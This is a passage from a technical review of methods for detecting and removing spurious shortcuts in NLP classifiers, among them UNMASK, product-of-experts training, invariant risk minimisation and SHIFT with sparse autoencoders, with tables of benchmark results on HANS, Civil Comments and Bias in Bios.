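| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

By this test, BERT uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa uses six. Three of the ten are versions of word overlap, and most of the others involve negation or absolute words, so they are not ten separate shortcuts. UNMASK found the known biases without being given a description of them, although GPT-4o's training data may have included one. A rerun of the first three steps with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, also found overlap, negation and length.

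A strong correlation in the data does not necessarily mean that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence of this, but the evidence is weak. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing the negation words did. The test used only 27 pairs, and by their own calculation it would have detected an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time.

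A more serious problem is that some rewrites may change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI rewrites and found that five had drifted towards "neutral", for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If one rewrite in ten changes the label, a perfect classifier's average probability could fall by up to 10 points, which is as large as many of the effects in the table. RoBERTa's results count against this explanation for the three patterns that only BERT uses, because RoBERTa's probabilities fell by less than 3 points on the same rewrites. The same comparison isn't possible for word overlap, which both models use and which is hard to remove without rewording much of the sentence.

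### Sentiment words and insults

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where they expected it to find no shortcuts. Each collection had ten patterns, which were lists of sentiment words such as "superb" or "worst". There were enough texts to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and BERT used none of them. The average change in probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB.

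The test shows only that BERT doesn't depend on the particular words listed. The rewritten review has to express the same opinion in other words, so BERT may still use other sentiment words. The ten patterns also leave out ratings such as "3 out of 10", which Bastings and colleagues describe as a real shortcut in these reviews, so the result doesn't show that IMDB is free of shortcuts.

The results for toxic comments make it harder to treat the editing test as a detector of spurious patterns. BERT used all ten patterns found in the Civil Comments data. The one with the largest effect was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered the probability of toxicity by 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that sentiment words are not spurious because they express what the classifier should measure. The same is true of insults in toxic comments. The editing test shows whether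 a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether it should. To exclude legitimate patterns, UNMASK relies mainly on its instruction to GPT-4o to propose patterns that don't matter to the task.

### Repairs without an importance penalty

Word overlap and sentence length aren't properties of any single word, so penalising the importance of individual words can't target them. UNMASK instead uses its patterns to rebalance the training data. For NLI, each pattern divides the sentence pairs into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels and the pattern's presence or absence. Taking equal numbers from each group makes the pattern useless for predicting the label.

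The simplest repair, *last-layer retraining*, freezes the fine-tuned model and trains a new output layer on the balanced groups. It assumes that ordinary training has produced features for both the real task and the shortcut, so only the output layer's weights need to change. The original method requires people to label the groups, but UNMASK's code labels them automatically.

*Product-of-experts* training keeps the original data and adds a small second model that sees only which patterns are present. During training, the two models' probabilities are multiplied and rescaled:

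$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid \text{patterns in } x).$$

Suppose there are two labels, the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the second model gives "contradiction" 0.9 because it detects a negation. The product also gives "contradiction" 0.9. If that label is correct, the loss is only 0.11, so the main model can reduce it only slightly by learning about negation. If that label is wrong, the loss is 2.30, and the main model has to learn what makes this pair an exception to reduce it. After training, developers discard the second model.

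The table gives accuracy on HANS in per cent. JTT, in the last row, needs no patterns. It trains a second classifier with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong.

| Training | BERT: reordered words | BERT: unbroken run | BERT: clause | BERT: all of HANS | RoBERTa: all of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 | 74.5 |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 27.2 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 56.8 | 76.7 |
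| Product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 | 78.0 |
| Product of experts, rare groups weighted more | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| JTT | 34.2 | 25.5 | 34.0 | 58.2 | 72.5 |

The best version raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. BERT still predicted "entailment" for nearly two thirds of the misleading pairs, and replacing it with an ordinary RoBERTa would have helped more than any of these repairs.

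Part of the gain may have little to do with the patterns UNMASK found. When Ravuru and Srivastava gave the product-of-experts method the ten single words most associated with labels, HANS accuracy rose to 60.5%, and this gain was about 70% of the gain with UNMASK's patterns. A list of words cannot express word overlap, so something else about the training must also reduce the bias. They ran the single-word version only once, and HANS results vary widely between runs, so the advantage of the richer patterns is uncertain.

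Last-layer retraining did not improve performance on HANS, the harder test, and it lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points. Yet it reduced measured reliance on the patterns, the average effect of removing them, by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts. Some of this reduction may have occurred because the classifier became less confident, which also makes changes in probability smaller.

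An explanation loss for such patterns could, in principle, penalise the squared difference between the outputs for the original and the rewritten text, much like Bansal and Sharma's penalty on the effect of a single feature. Ravuru and Srivastava did not train on the rewrites, because they wanted to keep them for testing and because edited data can introduce new artefacts.

### Identity groups in toxic comments

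Zhou and Zhu found that about 16% of the Civil Comments training comments that mention an identity group are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each pairing of a label (toxic or harmless) with one of eight identities.

Six of the ten patterns UNMASK found contain identity terms, and together they cover all eight identities except "male" and "female". The ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the identities. The table compares ways of finding the patterns. In each case, BERT's last layer was retrained using the resulting groups.

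| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 92.6 |
| Single words | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 90.4 |
| Single words, after UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 | 90.5 |
| Language model's patterns, without the tests | 65.1 ± 4.2 | 89.7 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 91.0 |

UNMASK matched the 70.1% published for last-layer retraining with human-labelled groups. Single words achieved about 45% of the improvement, or about 72% after filtering by UNMASK's statistical tests. They may have helped partly because balanced groups contain as many toxic comments as harmless ones, whatever the patterns are. The worst group under ordinary training was toxic comments that mention Christians, and a classifier that flags more comments will do better on that group.

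The editing test added little here. It excluded only one of the ten patterns, interjections, after a stricter check that removed one pattern at a time. Worst-group accuracy with all ten patterns was 70.7%, and the difference from using the remaining nine was well within the variation between runs.

With product-of-experts training, the ranking reversed. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's patterns and 69.3% with single words. For all eight identities, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy than single words on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, and lower accuracy on toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier had become less likely to link identity with toxicity, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse. Liu and Avci's penalty on identity words can also make a classifier miss abuse when a writer uses such a word as an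 insult. Averaged over the 16 groups, accuracy with the two sets of patterns differed by less than half a point, so the reversal mostly reflects which group happened to be worst.

### Patterns in preference data

Companies train chatbots partly with *reward models*, which score answers according to what people prefer. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first three steps of UNMASK to RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the part testing whether answers stay on topic, rejected answers more often had over 300 words (odds ratio 6.4) or more than three bullet points (odds ratio 6.1). In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" appeared more often in preferred answers (odds ratio 22.7). A word list could include that phrase but could not represent an answer's length or its number of bullet points.

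Some of these patterns may be legitimate. The strongest, with an odds ratio of 161, was refusing a request for personal information, which may well be the right response. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model, so a model may or may not use these correlations in the data. In the part of the data on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Either that part contains no such patterns, or code of this kind cannot express them.

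For the same reason, UNMASK largely cannot cover topics and writing styles, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. They also accept that rewriting a text to remove one pattern changes other things in it. The measured effect is therefore that of the whole edit, and may overstate how much any one pattern contributes.

### Repairs that need other information

UNMASK needs a language model to propose the patterns and rewrite the texts, at a cost of about $10 for the NLI experiment. Román Jaimes used language models to produce training data instead. His method first ranks two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses by

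$$\log(\text{count of the phrase with the label}) \times \log\frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{phrase})}{P(\text{label})}.$$

For "nobody is" and contradiction, the score is $7.5 \times 1.1 \approx 8.2$, the highest for that label. Using the plain count instead of its logarithm would put "in the" first because it is so common. GPT-5-mini then rewrote premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same, and two language models had to approve each rewrite. After these edits, "nobody is" appeared equally often with contradiction and entailment.

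Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small classifier on 14,631 of these rewrites, their originals and an equal amount of ordinary data that changed with each pass. The classifier then labelled both versions correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the ordinary data in training, SNLI accuracy fell to 84.1%. But the test rewrites came from the same process as the training ones, and none of them was neutral, so the classifier may partly have learned what such rewrites look like. He did not test it on HANS.

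Zhou and Zhu's method, *causally calibrated training*, doesn't need patterns or group labels. It fine-tunes BERT with a penalty that makes the features in its last layer less correlated, then retrains only the output layer, giving more weight to examples that the first model misclassified, on the assumption that they contradict its shortcuts. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. Zhou and Zhu ran their method once per dataset and took the other figures from earlier work. *Group DRO* trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

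| Training | Needs group labels | Civil Comments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 92.6 / 57.4 | 82.4 / 67.9 |
| JTT | No | 91.1 / 69.3 | 78.6 / 72.6 |
| Causally calibrated training | No | 90.0 / 70.7 | 80.7 / 75.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 87.2 / 70.1 | 82.1 / 74.7 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9 / 69.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

The method can also reduce reliance on style, which UNMASK's code can hardly describe. In one dataset, a language model had rewritten most negative restaurant reviews in the style of Hemingway and most positive ones in the style of Shakespeare. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 88.7%.

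Whether the method selects causal features, as its name implies, is less clear. The second stage also deletes each internal feature in turn and scores how necessary and sufficient it is for the label. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.9 with a feature and 0.2 without it. The standard lower bound on this score is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. Zhou and Zhu's formula instead subtracts the probability of a wrong label after the deletion, which gives $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. If deleting the feature leaves the probability at 0.9, their formula gives $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Training on this score would therefore favour predictions that don't depend on any single feature, which may well make a classifier more robust but does not identify the causal features.

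*Invariant risk minimisation* needs training data from at least two sources, or *environments*, in which the shortcut has different strengths. Suppose a word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The right amount of evidence to draw from it is 0.85 in log-odds in the first and 2.20 in the second, so no single weight suits both. The method adds a penalty for this kind of mismatch:

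$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(f) + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_{w}\,R^e(w f)\big|_{w=1}\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $R^e$ is the classification loss in environment $e$, $f$ is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. If making all the outputs slightly larger would lower the loss in an environment, the classifier is underconfident there and the penalty is positive. Like an explanation loss, this penalises a gradient, but the gradient is taken with respect to the scale of the output rather than any word, so nobody has to specify the shortcut.

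*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three datasets with three ways of creating a shortcut. With the shortcut reversed at test time, the method was 7 to 58 points more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations. On data like the training set, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate. For ten pairs of professions in a collection of biographies, with gender as the shortcut, the method raised average accuracy after the reversal from 43% to 79%.

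Grunenwald and colleagues created the environments by varying the strength of a known shortcut, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut cannot do. They report that earlier researchers found little benefit on NLI from using MNLI's natural genres as environments. They also trained only an output layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so it is uncertain how well the method works when the whole model is trained.

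On film reviews with planted actor names, the penalty's effect depended on its strength, $\lambda$. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. At $\lambda = 10$, the drop was 14.6 points and accuracy on the full test set stayed about the same. At $\lambda = 100$, the drop was 4.9 points, but accuracy on the full test set fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. Grunenwald and colleagues caution that the 4.9-point drop is an average in which opposite effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancel.

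## Biographies and gender: removing concepts inside the model

UNMASK's code can count words or compare lengths but can hardly describe a topic, a tone or the gender of the person a text is about. A biography reveals gender through pronouns, first names and words like "husband" or "née". A word list could cover many of these signs but probably not all. A language model may already have formed an internal representation that combines them, and a developer who finds that representation can switch it off.

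In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025, first released in 2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues describe SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a way to remove concepts inside a model. They tested it on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

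This training set has no exceptions to the shortcut, so a classifier that recognises gender fits the labels as well as one that recognises occupations. Rebalancing can't help without at least a few exceptions, such as male nurses. Invariant risk minimisation, which Grunenwald and colleagues tried on the same biographies, requires the shortcut's strength to vary across the training data. A person therefore has to specify that gender is irrelevant.

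Marks and colleagues used two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). They left the language models unchanged and trained only a linear output layer. For Pythia, the layer's input was the average of the model's internal vectors over all the words in the biography.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a model's internal vectors, called neurons, rarely have a clear meaning. One neuron in Pythia responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but also to any word in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers. A common explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so each concept is a direction that involves many neurons.

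A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, called a *feature*, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. For any given word, most of the $f_i$ are zero. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

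In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, an encoder computes the strengths as $f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat x = W_D f + b$, and the columns of $W_D$ are the features. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Here $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

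Pythia's vectors have 512 dimensions, and each of its autoencoders has 64 times as many features, or 32,768. In the vectors passed from one layer to the next, an average of 54 to 108 features were active per word. Marks and colleagues trained these autoencoders on about 2 billion words and word fragments of general text, without labels for gender or any other concept. Someone has to examine the texts that activate a feature before it can be named.

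The unexplained part $\epsilon$ accounted for 1–15% of the variation in Pythia's vectors. If $\epsilon$ contains information about gender, a person inspecting the features will not see it.

### Ranking features by their effect

SHIFT first looks for the features that influence the classifier. For a biography with the correct label $y$, a feature's effect is the increase in the classification loss when its strength becomes zero:

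$$\text{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

Removing an internal feature and measuring the rise in loss gives an occlusion score for that feature, as removing a word does for the word. Suppose a nurse's biography activates one feature for female pronouns, which adds 3 to the log-odds of "nurse", and one for nursing terms, which adds 1. The total of 4 gives "nurse" a probability of 98%. Removing the pronoun feature lowers the probability to 73% and raises the loss by 0.30, while removing the nursing feature lowers it only to 95% and raises the loss by 0.03. The nursing feature is a genuine reason for the prediction, but it scores low because the pronoun shortcut is strong enough to keep the probability high without it. The same can happen when scoring words.

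Computing the exact effect takes a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimate it with integrated gradients (IG), using ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. They add up each feature's effects over the words of a biography, average the totals over all the biographies, and keep the features above a threshold. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

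### Judging the features and switching them off

The researchers then inspected each feature on a web page showing the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to predict. One Pythia feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it as irrelevant. They kept another that responded to "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse". They marked 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features as irrelevant.

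People can make such judgements only if the features make sense to them. In a separate test, machine learning researchers rated how interpretable features and neurons were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 most influential features for the biographies averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

SHIFT sets the strengths of the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs. The developer can then retrain the output layer on the original training set with those features still at zero.

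In the table, "gender" is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The groups are the four combinations of occupation and gender. All figures are percentages on the balanced test set.

| Method | Pythia: occupation | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: occupation | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
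| Random features off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
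| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining mattered most for Gemma, where switching off almost all the influential features had removed most of what the output layer relied on. The retrained layer used other signs of occupation rather than gender.

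The concept bottleneck is the main competing method that also uses no balanced data. Marks and colleagues wrote down 20 keywords related to the two occupations, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation". They scored how closely the model's internal vector for each biography matched the vector of each keyword, and trained a classifier on those 20 scores alone. Because this classifier is trained on the restricted input, it is fairly compared with SHIFT after retraining. SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was 21 points higher on Pythia but only 6 points higher on Gemma, the larger model, so a short list of *relevant* words removed most of the problem there.

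### What the person contributes

With an importance penalty, a person chooses words and target scores before training. SHIFT instead starts from a trained classifier. A person examines a few dozen features that the model has formed and decides whether each one is relevant, without setting target scores or a penalty strength. Each decision applies to every text that activates the feature, including texts with words the person would not have thought to list.

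Switching a feature off is still an all-or-nothing decision, much like setting a word's importance to zero. Suppose a hate speech classifier has an early feature for immigrants and a later one for threats against a group. If the model computes the second from the first, someone who removes only the first would also stop the classifier from recognising "exterminate the immigrants". The biographies don't test for this problem, because gender is irrelevant to the occupation in all of them.

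Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for developers who do not know the shortcut in advance. But the researchers knew that gender was the shortcut when they judged the features. Someone without that knowledge might have kept some of the features they removed.

### Deleting the gendered words instead

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that these biographies are too easy a test. Its author deleted a short list of words, made up of pronouns and gendered titles, from the training biographies and trained an ordinary linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia. Accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, practically the same as SHIFT with retraining.

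On the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, SHIFT did better than deleting the words, which gave only 86.5% accuracy. But SHIFT's result also depended heavily on single words. Switching off just the ten irrelevant features at the model's input, before any layer has combined words, gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy. Switching off only the other 45 features gave 84% and 58.5%.

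The post recommends testing SHIFT on concepts that a model has to work out from context, such as the difference between an answer that is correct and one that merely pleases the user. It does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Importance penalties on word lists would work least well on these same concepts, so the results on the biographies don't show whether SHIFT can do more than those penalties.

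Later work suggests that removing concepts inside the model has one advantage over deleting words. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected features in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model. This reduced stereotypes linking occupations to race and gender, while the model could still recognise demographic groups from names as accurately as before. Deleting every sign of gender from the text would remove both the gender stereotypes and the model's ability to recognise gender. Choosing features by ranking their effects worked better for the occupational stereotypes, but ranking them by correlation worked better for bias about education.

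### From a repair to a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test called *spurious correlation removal*, one of eight measures in their SAEBench suite. The test trains a classifier on data with a built-in correlation, such as one between gender and occupation, then switches off the autoencoder features most strongly associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias this removes. A high score should mean that the autoencoder stores the concept in a few features that contain little else.

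No person judges the features in this version. The test requires the unwanted concept to be known beforehand, so it measures the quality of an autoencoder, not whether anyone could use it to discover a shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of features switched off from 5 to 500 and mainly report results for 20, few enough for a person to check by hand. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, scored best.

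Researchers have since used the score to judge new kinds of autoencoder. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses it as one of five quality measures, and *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports mixed results on SAEBench after brief extra training. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined several autoencoders, either by averaging ones that started from different random values or by training each new one on what the previous ones had failed to reproduce. They report that these combinations removed spurious correlations better than a single autoencoder did.

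*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) modifies training to keep the direction that detects each feature aligned with the direction that reconstructs it. This raised the score on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training scored slightly better with about 110 or fewer active features per word, and aligned training scored better above that.

These gains may mean little, because the score is unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so the correct dictionary was available for comparison. With ten features switched off, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 switched off, autoencoders that recovered the true features better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

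On a real language model, the ten-feature score fell during training for two of four autoencoders. Repeating the test on the same autoencoder also gave different scores. A typical score was 0.17, and two scores from single runs had to differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, advises against using this measure. Because his results concern the benchmark, they don't affect the accuracies that Marks and colleagues measured on balanced biographies.

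### A punctuation artefact that a simpler method also found

Autoencoders could also help people find shortcuts they don't suspect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One feature separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, yet it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

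To check whether they had needed the autoencoder, the researchers then trained an ordinary logistic regression on the language model's internal vectors and applied it to 2.8 million words and word fragments of general text. It also responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same artefact. This weakens the case for autoencoders, but the researchers already knew the answer when they ran the simpler check. They acknowledge that a single classifier reveals only its strongest pattern, while an autoencoder can separate several.

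They also found that adding classifiers built on autoencoder features to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement across 113 classification datasets, even when examples were few or labels were wrong.

They also tried an automated method similar to SHIFT. A language model described the eight features that best separated the classes in a task, and another ranked them by relevance. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature improved AUC on unfamiliar data, by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, all eight features seemed necessary. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of data, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

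A person who reads only examples that activate a feature can easily give it too broad a name. One of the relevant features, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing that phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. It represented an English expression rather than the concept of a living room. Switching off an equally narrow "gender" feature would leave other signs of gender influencing the classifier.

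### Browsing features with SAEfarer

In September 2026, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini released *SAEfarer*, a tool for inspecting text classifiers, in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main example is a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight of which are active for each word.

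The tool ranks features by how often the classifier makes a chosen prediction or mistake when they are active. For example, a user might choose "business" as the predicted label and "science and technology" as the true one. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the classifier makes this mistake on 30 of them, the feature scores 15%. The user can then read the passages that activate the feature most and type in new text to test their interpretation of it.

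A high SAEfarer score shows only that the feature and the mistake occur together, because SAEfarer leaves the classifier unchanged. SHIFT measures what happens when a feature is removed. Rankings based on mistakes would also miss gender in the biographies if the user had only the original kind of data, where the shortcut always gives the right answer.

Five PhD students who study interpretability each tried the tool on the news classifier for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles and groups of related features. Some features made no sense to them or didn't respond to test sentences as expected, and one student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The pilot collected opinions and did not measure whether users could find a known shortcut.

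### Naming the concept first

Researchers can also start with a concept and measure how strongly a classifier responds to it. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) did this for abusive language in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*. Their concept was the description of a protected group with words of negative emotion, which often accompanies abuse but isn't enough to establish it. For example, "You have to stop calling them disgusting" contains the same elements as an insult but opposes it.

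Their method doesn't need an autoencoder. It works in four steps:

1. Write short example sentences that express the concept, by combining names of groups with words for disgust or anger.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the internal vectors of these sentences from those of random texts. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v_C$, is the *concept activation vector*.
3. For each text $x$ in a test collection, measure how quickly the abuse score $h$ rises when its internal vector $e(x)$ moves in that direction: $S_C(x) = \nabla h(e(x)) \cdot v_C$.
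4. Calculate the share of texts for which $S_C$ is positive, and the sum of the positive values divided by the number of texts. Compare both with the results for random concepts.

If four texts have values of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the share is 0.5 and the size is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. The share shows whether the classifier associates the concept with abuse, and the size shows how strongly. Nejadgholi and colleagues added the size because a classifier that relies too heavily on the concept could have the same share as one that merely uses it.

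They compared three classifiers based on RoBERTa and checked the results with 140 hateful and 140 harmless HateCheck sentences that all contain the concept. The error rate, averaged over all possible thresholds, was 40% for the classifier trained on Jigsaw data, 41% for Civil Comments and 50%, no better than guessing, for TweetEval. The concept scores led to similar conclusions about which classifier relied on the concept most, without the need for labelled test sentences.

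The person's contribution here is more like writing a word list than using SHIFT, since they have to suspect the concept and write examples of it. But the concept combines a group with an emotion, which no penalty on single words can represent. Nejadgholi and colleagues use the scores to choose between classifiers, not to correct them. A developer could in principle add $S_C$ to the training loss, but would need a target value for it. Zero would be wrong because the concept is often part of what makes a sentence abusive.
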